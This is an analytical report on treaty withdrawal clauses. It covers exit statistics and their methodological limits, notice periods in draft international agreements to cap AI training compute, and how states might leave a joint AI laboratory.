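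A small exempt state can become a large problem if the banned activity moves there. If one member of the Montreal Protocol could have refused the phase-out of CFCs, manufacturers could have moved their factories there and exported to the rest. Norway's opt-out carries less of this risk because few countries can buy its whale products. Norway has a reservation to the separate ban on international trade in these products, but according to the Animal Welfare Institute, this lets it trade only with countries that have their own reservations, such as Iceland and Japan, or that are outside the trade treaty.

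Exempting one state from a rule can undermine a treaty if the other members' restraint depends on that state's, as it did under the Washington Naval Treaty. It can also do so if the rule fails unless everyone follows it, as when a single country hides an outbreak that then spreads abroad. Neither was true of Bolivia's reservation, which covered traditional uses of the coca leaf within Bolivia and left the controls on cocaine in place.

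The answer also depends on the purpose one has in mind. The stated purpose in the whaling convention's preamble is to conserve whales so that the industry can develop in an orderly way, and Norway's hunt may be compatible with that. But many of today's members want commercial whaling to end, and any opt-out defeats that aim.

Drafters can discourage opt-outs by attaching penalties to them. The 1947 world trade agreement let a country suspend its commitments when imports seriously injured its producers. If the country did not compensate its trading partners, they could withdraw equivalent concessions. Governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Helfer reports that compensation and retaliation nevertheless became rare, and that members came to rely on challenging unjustified suspensions before the World Trade Organization's dispute body, as they did when the United States imposed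 emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

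## What the statistics say about exit clauses and lasting membership

Most of the exits described so far made the news, but the thousands of memberships that continue rarely do. Scholars have therefore counted how often states leave using treaty registers, chiefly the one the United Nations has kept since 1945. A few have also coded the wording of exit clauses.

### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties (those with three or more parties) and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or 4.8 withdrawals per 100 ratifications. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted 572 withdrawals and 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties between 1945 and 2010, or 0.8 per 100. Helfer's rate is six times as high, although both used UN records and their periods largely overlap.

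Schmidt and Helfer define withdrawal differently. Schmidt began with 1,430 withdrawals, close to Helfer's total, and then removed those that states had coordinated or that merely replaced one commitment with another. When the World Trade Organization replaced the old trade agreement, for example, governments left the agreement and joined the organization. Greece left several economic agreements on joining the European Economic Community in 1981, because the Community already belonged to them. That left 572 cases in which one state withdrew and the others stayed bound. Helfer kept the replacements in his total. Both counts include what Helfer calls "housekeeping", when a foreign ministry withdraws from old treaties that no longer matter.

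They also count ratifications differently. Schmidt counts every act by which a state becomes bound, such as taking over a predecessor state's treaties or accepting an amendment. This broad definition probably explains why Schmidt's total is more than twice Helfer's.

Helfer's figures for five-year periods come closer than either percentage to measuring the risk that a member will leave in a particular year. In ten of his twelve periods, withdrawals equalled 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of all the ratifications made since 1945, or roughly one to three exits a year for every thousand memberships.

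Exits are also rare when counted by treaty. Helfer found that 191 of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5 per cent) had lost at least one member through withdrawal. The share was 14 per cent for treaties from the first five years after the war. He suggests that treaties may have a shelf life, but older treaties have also had more time to lose members.

Some of the omissions make exit clauses much harder to judge. Helfer excluded notices that a state revoked before they took effect, although a revoked notice, like Hungary's to the International Criminal Court, is the best evidence that a notice period kept a state in a treaty. He also excluded treaties with no exit clause, the obvious comparison for treaties that have one. No register records governments that stop complying without telling anyone.

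States that leave formally seem to respect the notice period. Schmidt examined the first exit from each of the treaties concerned, 222 in all, and found only two that gave too little notice. The United Kingdom gave four days' notice instead of three months when it left a European agreement on visas for refugees in 2003, and China gave none when it left the International Rice Commission, which required six months. Schmidt warns that the register probably misses the most flagrant violations.

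### Which clauses states choose and sign

Research on clause design is mostly about why clauses are strict. Koremenos and Nau linked longer notice periods to the temptation to cheat. Their sample had 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental, according to Peacock and colleagues. Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019) reports that Koremenos's later book confirmed this link, as well as the one between longer lock-in periods and promises that a government may come to regret. These results describe the clauses negotiators wrote and don't measure how long members stayed.

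Peacock and colleagues come a step closer, because they study how states respond to a clause once it is written. In a draft of January 2020 they coded the notice periods of 619 environmental treaties:

| Notice period | Share of treaties |
|---|---|
| None stated | About 36 per cent |
| Less than twelve months | Just over 25 per cent |
| Exactly twelve months | About 34 per cent |
| More than twelve months | About 2 per cent |

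They then estimated how the notice period affected the odds (the chance of signing divided by the chance of not signing) that a state would sign. They accounted for the treaty's subject, how many states had already signed and what the state had signed before.

Between 2004 and 2014, the odds of signing a treaty with more than twelve months' notice were over ten times the odds for one with exactly twelve. The odds for treaties with shorter notice were about a sixth of those for treaties with exactly twelve months. This pattern fits the idea that states value protection against a partner's sudden departure. Long notice was also associated with higher odds of ratification, but they were less than three times as high as with twelve months' notice.

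Peacock and colleagues' own check on an earlier period undermines the finding. Between 1994 and 2004, the odds of signing a treaty with long notice were about a sixtieth of those for one with twelve months' notice. The researchers infer that the effect changed over time. A simpler explanation is that only about a dozen of the 619 treaties (2 per cent) have long notice, so a few popular or unpopular ones could produce either result. In both periods, states were more likely to sign a treaty if they had already signed others with the same length of notice, which suggests habit.

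Even solid evidence of how exit clauses affect signing would not show how they affect whether states stay. States might sign a treaty because it is hard to leave and still leave it ten years later.

Huikuri and Shim's collection of exit clauses is by far the largest, covering 2,536 investment treaties, nearly all between two countries. Of these treaties, 3 per cent allow a party to leave at any time. Another 49 per cent allow a party to leave at any time after a first term, often of ten years. A further 35 per cent allow withdrawal during a window at the end of each term and renew automatically if no party withdraws. Under Oman's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, a government that misses the twelve-month window is bound for another twenty years.

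Huikuri and Shim used these terms to calculate how long each treaty would bind a state that tried to end it the day after ratifying, including any years for which existing investments stay protected. A treaty with a fixed first term of ten years and ten years of protection afterwards would bind the state for twenty years.

Huikuri and Shim found that democracies exporting capital agreed to longer lock-in periods in investment treaties the less democratic the receiving country was. Autocratic exporters showed no such pattern. Huikuri and Shim explain that a democracy wants an early way out in case foreign investors challenge its own regulations, but gives this up when the partner looks likely to seize its companies' property. The fear has some basis, since 19 per cent of investors' claims against autocracies between 1993 and 2017 alleged outright seizure, compared with 10 per cent of those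 against democracies.

### What a state loses by leaving

A government may stay in a treaty because it fears how others will react if it leaves, whatever the exit clause allows. Schmidt tried to measure that reaction by looking at which treaties other states joined after a state withdrew.

If Canada leaves a fishing treaty, Schmidt's method compares the remaining members with outsiders that share at least one other treaty with Canada. It counts how many of the treaties Canada already belongs to are joined by each state each year. If the members' count falls after the exit and the outsiders' count does not, the exit is the likely cause. To make the comparison fair, Schmidt matched each member with up to five outsiders that had similar trade, political systems and past cooperation with the leaver. The main analysis used only the first exit from each treaty, because one exit makes others more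 likely and states might already be reacting to an earlier exit when a later one happens.

Over seven years, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the leaver than the comparison suggests they would have without the exit. Schmidt estimates 339 ratifications instead of 368 for an average treaty with 25 members. Non-members did not change their behaviour, and cooperation had generally not been falling before the exit.

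The lack of reaction from states outside the treaty supports Helfer's view that an orderly withdrawal does little harm to a state's reputation for keeping its word. Former partners cooperated less with the state that left, even though almost all of these exits followed the rules. Schmidt attributes this to damaged relations, not to a general loss of trust. The drop in cooperation was larger when a major power left, when the treaty had at least twenty members and when it was the charter of an international organisation. Leaving an economic or security treaty also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment.

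Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the evidence on them is limited. Schmidt adds a case study of France, which left the NATO agreement on the status of allied troops in 1966 under President Charles de Gaulle. Although President Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials to avoid recriminations, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France from that year. By 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death, cooperation had returned to its earlier level. France's recovery may be unusual, because in the wider data countries that left treaties lost about the same amount of cooperation whether or not they had changed leaders.

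A loss of 8 per cent is real but modest, and it can deter states from leaving only if governments foresee it. A minister with a strong reason to leave would probably accept 29 fewer ratifications.

In studies of international organisations, politics is also the main factor in withdrawal. Across 493 such organisations, states have withdrawn about 200 times since 1945. They were more likely to leave when their foreign policy had drifted away from the other members' and when another member had already left. Nationalism was not the main cause. These studies could not test the effect of exit clauses because nobody had coded the clauses for enough organisations.

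### Why none of this isolates the clause

Some of the datasets track exits and others compare exit clauses, but none does both, so they cannot show how exit clauses relate to how long members stay.

| Study | Sample | Compares exit clauses | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer | 5,416 multilateral treaties | No | How often states leave |
| Schmidt | 2,579 multilateral treaties | No | How others treat a state that left |
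| Koremenos and Nau | 86 agreements | Yes | Why some clauses are stricter |
| Peacock and colleagues | 619 environmental treaties | Yes, by notice period | Which treaties states sign |
| Huikuri and Shim | 2,536 investment treaties | Yes | Why some clauses are stricter |

Even after merging them, the results can badly mislead because states choose their clauses. In an invented example, 100 treaties are among steady partners and 100 are among risky ones. With an easy exit clause, 4 per cent of the steady treaties and 20 per cent of the risky ones lose a member within ten years. A strict clause halves these figures to 2 and 10 per cent. Negotiators know which partners are risky, so they put strict clauses in 75 of the risky treaties and only 25 of the steady ones. As a result, 8 per cent of treaties lose a member under either type of clause, and the strict clause appears to have no effect.

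| Clause | Steady treaties that lose a member | Risky treaties that lose a member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 per cent of 25 = 0.5 | 10 per cent of 75 = 7.5 | 8 of 100 |
| Easy | 4 per cent of 75 = 3 | 20 per cent of 25 = 5 | 8 of 100 |

In this example, a strict clause halves the risk for any treaty that has one, but a researcher who compared the totals would conclude that strict clauses make no difference. Huikuri and Shim show that real negotiators behave somewhat like this, because democracies demand stricter terms from partners they distrust.

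The statistics can also overstate the effect of exit clauses. Huikuri and Shim note that democracies are more likely to leave international organisations and face more pressure to ask for easy exit clauses. Easy clauses and frequent exits would then appear together even if the clauses had no effect. States that mean to stay may also accept strict terms more readily than states with doubts, which would make strict clauses seem better at keeping members than they are.

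Researchers can correct for some of this by comparing states with similar governments, trade and power, but they cannot observe how much a government trusted its partners on the day it signed. Power also complicates the comparison because it affects both the exit terms and the decision to leave. A capital exporter can usually dictate the exit terms of an investment treaty, and a powerful state can more easily bear the consequences of leaving one.

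Exits are so rare that even a perfect comparison might not show whether long notice periods reduce them. The environmental treaties that Peacock and colleagues studied had about ten signatories each in 2014, so the dozen with long notice periods had perhaps 120 between them. At two exits a year per thousand memberships, one would expect two or three exits in ten years. If long notice halved the risk, one would expect about one, and nobody could tell that difference from chance.

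### What a better test would compare

A good test of whether exit delays keep states in a treaty would compare states whose delays differ for reasons unrelated to their wish to leave. ILO labour conventions come close to allowing this. A government that takes office during a convention's one-year exit window can leave promptly, while one that takes office just after the window closes must wait nine years to give notice. National elections do not follow the ILO's calendar, so the delay a government faces is largely a matter of luck. If delay keeps states in, countries whose governments just missed a window should be more likely to still be members after the next one closes than countries whose governments took office during a window.

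If a lock-in only postpones exits, notices should cluster as soon as it ends, as the first American notice under the Paris Agreement would suggest. If members instead grow attached to a treaty while locked in, they should leave less often afterwards than members of similar treaties of the same age that never had a lock-in.

India ended 75 investment treaties between 1995 and 2021, so one could compare how long each lasted under its own exit terms. That would hold India's politics fairly constant, but it would measure how long the terms delayed India's exit, not whether they led India to reconsider leaving.

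Any of these tests should include revoked notices and record whether members comply as well as whether they stay.

### The American order of January 2026

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave dozens of international bodies at once. Helfer counted an average of about 37 withdrawals a year from multilateral treaties between 1975 and 2004, or one every ten days. Several dozen exits by one government would therefore match a year or two of withdrawals worldwide at that rate.

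Even if the order led to sixty formal withdrawals, the long-run rate would hardly change. Adding them to Schmidt's 572 would raise the share from 0.77 to 0.85 per cent of ratifications. The number of formal withdrawals may be lower than sixty, because not every international body has its own treaty. A government can leave a UN programme by no longer attending or paying, and its departure would not be recorded in a treaty register. Where there is a treaty, the order does not itself end membership. The United States gave notice under the 1992 climate convention seven weeks after the order, and remains a party until February 2027.

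The order does show that an average exit rate is a poor guide to what a particular government will do. India, Ecuador and Indonesia already accounted for more than two thirds of the investment treaty terminations that Huikuri and Shim count. Helfer could not tell from his data whether a few states were also responsible for most exits from multilateral treaties. If they were, the average of one to three exits per thousand memberships a year overstates the risk for most governments and greatly understates it for one that has decided to leave many bodies at once. Drafters who expect such a government to join should plan for its departure, even though the average is low.

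The order may also lead to further exits, since departures tend to prompt others. If Schmidt's results still hold, the order should affect cooperation more than usual, because a major power is leaving and some of the treaties are charters of organisations. This will take years to show up in the ratification figures.

The order allows a comparison of exit clauses within one government, much like the one India's treaties would allow, because the same president decided on the same day to leave many bodies with different exit terms. The next president takes office in January 2029, three years after the order. If the administration gives notice promptly, notice periods of one or two years will have ended by then, so the next president could preserve a membership only if its exit clause required a much longer wait.

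## Withdrawal clauses in draft agreements to limit AI

No agreement limiting the development of advanced AI is in force, but researchers have drafted withdrawal terms for such agreements. They usually assume that the agreement would cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Such a cap roughly limits what the system can do, and inspectors can check compliance because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips.

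### Three proposals and a signed convention

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban any system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Its withdrawal clause closely follows the NPT's, including the duty to state the extraordinary events that prompted the withdrawal. However, the notice period is six months instead of three, and notice goes only to the depositary, not to the Security Council. The withdrawing party does not have to give up any chips.

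The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. MIRI wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until they know how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training AI with more than 10²⁴ operations, restrict some AI research, and keep every cluster of more than 16 advanced chips in a monitored facility.

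MIRI's agreement would have no end date. Its Article XV uses the supreme-interests wording but requires twelve months' notice and omits the duty to state the extraordinary events. During those twelve months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Once it has left, members may still take "Protective Actions" against it, from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

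Finke (2026) recommends exit terms in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* but does not draft a whole treaty. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

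The Council of Europe (2024) has already opened an AI treaty for signature, but that treaty sets no cap. It requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A party may denounce it at any time without giving reasons. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so a notice received on 10 March would take effect on 1 July.

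Easy exit makes sense for the Council of Europe's convention, because a country that left it would gain no head start in building powerful AI. Nobody can use the withdrawal clause yet, because the convention has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, of which only the European Union has ratified.

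| Text | Duration | Notice period | Reasons required | Duties on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft | No end date | Six months | Yes, a statement of the extraordinary events | None |
| MIRI's Article XV | Unlimited | Twelve months | The state must decide that its supreme interests are in danger, but need not explain | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
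| Finke's recommendation | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Four months | Yes, extraordinary events | None |
| Council of Europe convention | No end date | Three to four months | No | None |

None of these texts has a lock-in period.

### How Finke arrives at four months

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined the agreement, and that some states with much less capacity to develop AI have not. He thinks a member would most plausibly want to leave if an outsider that had been far behind had obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and had just started to build the data centre to house them. Once the data centre was running, the outsider would be roughly level with the leading members. Finke wants a member to be able to leave in time to stay ahead.

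The notice period should therefore be no longer than the outsider's building time. According to figures Finke takes from the research institute Epoch AI, the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is twelve months, but one company completed a facility for frontier AI in about four months. Finke uses the shorter figure, which is safer for a member that fears being overtaken.

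His survey of older treaties mistakenly gives the NPT's notice period as six months. It is three, so four months is slightly longer than the NPT requires. The error does not affect his recommendation, which is based on construction times. He adds that four months would be relatively short among the agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

The calculation works only if members notice the construction at once. Suppose the outsider needs four months to build the data centre and the members discover the site after two. A member that gives four months' notice that day will be free of the agreement two months after the data centre is finished. The longest notice period that frees a member in time is the building time minus the time it takes to discover the site, which here is two months. If construction takes twelve months, four months' notice is short enough as long as the members discover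 the site within eight months.

Being two months late might not matter much. The outsider in this scenario has only enough chips to match the cap, so the members would lose their lead but not fall behind. They could also raise the cap together, and then nobody would have to leave. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which is a strange example because any of its five parties could end that treaty for all of them on two years' notice.

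### What the remaining members need

Finke works out how long a departing member can safely wait. The remaining members, by contrast, want at least as much notice as they need to respond. They might need to negotiate with the departing state, check whether it has already begun a forbidden training run, agree on sanctions, or prepare to leave as well. If the notice period is too short, a rival will be training without limits while they are still deciding what to do.

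Scher and colleagues come close to this argument when they discuss "breakout time", the time a country would need to build superintelligence if it openly defied the agreement. They accept that it could be short, because their draft lets countries keep their existing chips under supervision. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, which would give others much longer to stop it. But they chose their twelve months to leave ample time for disarming the departing state, and did not calculate the figure from how long a response would take.

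A notice period can satisfy both sides if the remaining members can respond before the outsider's data centre is ready. In the table below, the building times come from Finke and the other figures are invented.

| Outsider's building time | Time until members discover it | Longest notice the departing member can accept | Time the others need to respond | Notice periods that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
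| 4 months | None | 4 months | 3 months | 3 to 4 months |
| 4 months | None | 4 months | 8 months | None |
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months | 8 months | 8 to 10 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | None |

In the second and fourth rows, no notice period solves the problem, but the members could change the other numbers. If they tracked sales of AI chips, they might learn of the outsider's plans before construction began. They could also prepare their response in advance. MIRI's draft does some of this by requiring a member to answer another's concerns within five days and to admit inspectors within 24 hours after the governing council calls for an inspection.

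If other members decide to follow a departing member out, they will be free later than it is by however long they took to decide, whether the notice period is four months or twelve. Drafters could remove this lag by copying the whaling convention, which gives other members a month to respond to a notice so that they can all leave on the same day. But this would make it easier for one departure to set off a general exit, which MIRI particularly wants to prevent.

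The conflict between the two sides also depends on why a state is leaving. A member that wants to build more powerful AI than the agreement allows faces no outside deadline, so there is no good reason to give it a short notice period. An agreement could therefore require twelve months' notice as a rule and four if inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to the cap. But somebody would have to judge the departing state's reasons. Supreme-interests clauses leave that judgement to the state itself, and the two great powers would probably resist giving it to anyone else.

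### How far AI could advance during the notice period

A year's notice may be more of a burden under an AI agreement than under most treaties because the technology changes so fast. One common measure of progress is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for them. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this length has doubled every 4.2 months on software tasks since late 2024, or every 4 months if one especially capable recent model is included. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI developer Anthropic, also gives a doubling time of roughly four months, down from an earlier seven.

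If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months. The table starts from 12 hours, the length of task that Anthropic reports one of its models managed in early 2026.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length | A 12-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months (Finke) | 1 | 2 times | 24 hours |
| Six months (Miotti) | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 34 hours |
| Twelve months (MIRI) | 3 | 8 times | 96 hours |
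| Four years (a new party to the Paris Agreement) | 12 | 4,096 times | About 25 years of full-time work |

The last row mainly shows that nobody should extend the trend that far, because a small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over four years. With AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks, growth over four years would be about 1,200 times instead of 4,096. Over four months, it would be 1.8 times instead of 2. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. An AI system that can handle tasks eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous.

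A cap on computing power would change the rate of doubling. Developers achieved the recent doublings while they were free to use more and more computing power, and Anthropic expects a sudden fall in the supply of computing power to slow progress. Under a cap, AI would still improve, but only through better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap could achieve after one year what would take three times as many operations today, and after four years what would take 81 times as many. These figures measure efficiency rather than task length, so they cannot replace those in the table. MIRI's agreement would also slow these efficiency gains by restricting research on algorithms.

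Members would also remain under the cap during the notice period, while an outsider would not. The four-month doubling is therefore a rough guide to how much an outsider with plenty of chips could gain while a member waits to leave. An outsider short of chips would probably advance more slowly. A government that believes it is in a race would still find three doublings hard to accept. A delay like the Paris Agreement's would make the right to withdraw nearly useless in an emergency.

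Better algorithms also make the end of a fixed term more dangerous than the beginning. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year during Finke's five-year agreement, the same number of operations would achieve 243 times as much by the end. Companies could then immediately start training on a much larger scale. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would use its last months to prepare, and that lobbyists could organise around the renewal date. A government that wanted to leave might not need the withdrawal clause, because it could refuse to extend the agreement in the fifth year.

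### Leaving only after disarming

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for making a departing state disarm. They want barriers to withdrawal because they fear that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others would follow. They also believe that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no state, member or not, can be allowed to build one. They hope to avoid a war as well, because other members have less reason to attack a state that has given up its chips.

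They admit that these measures go beyond anything they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. Their nearest precedent for acting against a former member is Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea. It is only a partial precedent, because the Council acted under its own UN Charter powers and in response to a nuclear test. Article XV, by contrast, would preserve the members' claim to use force against a former member without the Council's approval.

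Under Article XV, a state still decides alone whether to leave, and afterwards it no longer has to report its training runs or admit the agreement's inspectors. For a country without large data centres, this is close to an ordinary right to withdraw. But the agreement's main restriction still applies after a state leaves, and the state must give up any large chip clusters it has. Members, by contrast, may keep theirs in monitored facilities and use them for permitted work, such as running existing AI systems.

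Whether this defeats the purpose of a withdrawal clause depends on how one sees the danger. If an outsider were about to overtake the members, as in Finke's scenario, a member that withdrew to protect its supreme interests would need its chips to compete, but Article XV would take them away. MIRI argues that competing would protect nobody and that the members should stop the outsider instead. A right to leave and build superintelligence is useless if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including its builders. A government that sees advanced AI mainly as a source of military and economic power will think the clause fails in the only emergency that matters.

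That government may then refuse to join, as the insurance argument for exit clauses predicts, or it might join and cheat. Finke warns that violations are more likely when an agreement leaves members too little sovereignty. Under Article XV, a state that gives proper notice must hand over its chips within the year, while a state that builds a secret data centre keeps its chips unless somebody finds the site. The draft relies on inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to make cheating riskier than leaving.

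Article XV says that the departing state "shall cooperate" during the twelve months, but it does not make withdrawal conditional on disarmament. A state that refused to give up its chips would be in breach, but on the most natural reading its withdrawal would still take effect when the year ended. Asada drew the same distinction between duties and conditions for the NPT's notice rules. The drafters could make disarmament a condition by postponing withdrawal until inspectors have certified the disarmament. The state would then lose its right to leave by its own decision, because the inspectors, or the governments that control them, could keep it in the agreement by withholding the certificate.

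The difficulty is greatest if the departing state is the United States or China. According to MIRI's *Summary*, these two would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which decides unanimously. The Council approves where a departing state's chips go and rules on violations, so a departing member could block a finding against itself unless the rules excluded it from such votes. The book that inspired the draft, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a version of the clause on its website. This version, *Article XV*, has an international agency supervise the disarmament alone, without the Council, but an agency could not make a nuclear power surrender its data centres either.

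The threat of protective action is meant to supply the missing enforcement. Article XII of MIRI's draft bases such action on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, on the grounds that the danger may develop fast enough to justify acting first. But Article 51 applies to an armed attack, and training an AI system is not one in any ordinary sense. Members would promise each other not to retaliate against justified strikes. A former member might no longer feel bound by that promise, and if it had nuclear weapons, its former partners would hesitate to attack. North Korea's example is discouraging here too, since sanctions did not stop its weapons programme, as Scher and colleagues concede.

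Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that would not depend on the departing state's cooperation, but they left these out of their draft, which they describe as using only minimal deterrence. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences, or members could place their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. These measures would make it much harder to leave with working chips, but each government would have to accept them when it joined, and the switches could also be used against a member that was keeping its promises.

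## Leaving a joint AI laboratory

States could build advanced AI together in a shared laboratory instead of limiting it. Like the members of CERN and ITER, they would have to settle who pays and who keeps the machine when a member leaves. They would also have a problem that those laboratories never had, because their most valuable product would be a computer file that anyone with access could copy.

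### The proposals and what they say about leaving

People often call a joint AI laboratory a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for one to Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist who wanted a large international research effort that shared its results globally. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the phrase for a joint project to share the cost of a large computing cluster. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts and finds no consistent view of the organisation's purpose.

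*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for a Brussels think tank, is the most detailed European plan for a joint AI laboratory. The laboratory would cost an estimated €30 to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Its founding members would be European states and a few trusted partners such as Canada. The membership chapter allows for expelling a state that passes on technology without permission, but neither it nor the funding chapter sets terms for a state that wants to leave.

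Petropoulos and colleagues take inspiration from CERN for long-term funding and describe its members as committed for at least seven years. But CERN's lock-in period expired long ago. To get the same commitment from later members, drafters would have to count the years from each member's own entry, as ESO does, or from the start of each new machine.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of middle powers in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and China's at 15, and fear that either could cut other countries off. The partners would pool their data centres and rely as little as possible on computing power in non-member states. None of the memo's four chapters is devoted to leaving. By inference, a departure could create the dependence they want to avoid, because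 the departing member's data centres would then be in a non-member state.

A third model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Its members had free access to all its inventions and technical data. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, recommends it as a pattern for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The paper proposes no exit terms and leaves enforcement to later work.

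Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and eight other founding members would share 15 per cent. The United States would also host half of the computing power. The draft has no withdrawal clause, but it is meant as an interim arrangement, which the members would replace within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. A dissatisfied member could presumably refuse to join the replacement. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, also began with interim agreements, and the United States had to accept a smaller share of the votes when permanent ones took effect in 1973.

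*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes furthest towards a single project. It proposes that only one institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI, at one highly secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore. It does not mention withdrawal by a member or by the host, which would have the whole facility on its territory.

### What a leaver could take

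A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. According to Scher and colleagues, current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A member with access to the file could copy it the day before giving notice, so no notice period, however long, protects the weights.

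Staff would also take home what they had learned. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* counts this among CERN's strengths, because scientists return to their own institutions and spread their knowledge. Petropoulos and colleagues want the same for AI, but Hausenloy and colleagues would have scientists sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and would bar them from similar projects after leaving. But if a scientist went home to a country that had left the laboratory, enforcement would probably depend on that country's courts, and its government might prefer to employ the scientist.

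Chips are harder to move but easier for the host state to seize, because it controls the electricity, roads and police around the data centre. A departing host could keep the building even if the treaty gave ownership to the laboratory. This is also an inference, since no joint AI laboratory exists to test it.

A state that left could not take models the laboratory had not yet trained, or computing power in other members' territory. If the laboratory ran its models at a central site and let members use them over the internet, the state could also lose that access overnight. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes a similar loss of access in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, which then had to disable it. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, stresses that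 America's allies lost the model as a side effect of a domestic security decision.

The same episode shows why it matters who is leaving. A central site protects the other members when a user leaves, but they lose access if the host state leaves. The Czech Republic, Poland and Moldova have ended their membership of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, while Russia, as the host, still has the institute. Russia also provides most of the money and staff, according to *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026).

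### A host gives notice

In this invented example, three states share the cost of a laboratory equally. The host state has 40 per cent of the chips on its soil, and the other two have 30 per cent each. The treaty enters into force on 1 January 2028, and the host announces on 1 July 2029 that it is leaving.

If the data centres cost €25 billion, as in the European plan, each state has paid about €8.3 billion, while the host has €10 billion worth of equipment on its territory. Without that equipment, the other two would have to expand their own capacity by two thirds to restore the original total. A training run that took 90 days on all the chips would take at least 150 days on the remaining 60 per cent.

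They can start replacing the lost capacity at once. Finke uses construction times for a large data centre of four months at the fastest and twelve on current plans. At that pace, the replacement would be ready between 1 November 2029 and 1 July 2030, if the chips are for sale. The table applies four sets of exit terms to these dates. Its contents are inferences from the treaties that use such terms.

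| Exit terms | Earliest lawful exit | What the other two can do alone | What depends on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit clause | When both others consent, or 1 July 2030 if the host can show an implied right to leave | Refuse consent or set a price for it; have replacements ready by 1 July 2030 | Keeping its chips in service during the dispute |
| Supreme-interests clause, three months' notice | 1 October 2029 | Dispute the reasons, but not stop the exit; replacements arrive one to nine months after it | Keeping its chips in service for three months, then handing them over or renting them out |
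| Three-year lock-in plus one year's notice | 1 January 2032 | Treat the announcement as invalid; have replacements ready at least 18 months before the exit | Keeping its chips in service for another 30 months |
| ITER-style terms with a bar on host withdrawal | None while the treaty lasts | Reject the notice; have replacements ready by 1 July 2030 | Keeping its chips in service for decades, and agreeing to arbitration if it refuses |

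Without an exit clause, the host would have to rebut the presumption against withdrawal. It could point out that Waldock once listed the founding treaties of international organisations among those that states may leave. It could also plead a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members'. That plea would probably fail, because the change must be one that the parties did not foresee, and papers already discuss this one. The host's best chance is to bargain, since only two governments need to consent. In return, they could ask for the chips or money to replace them.

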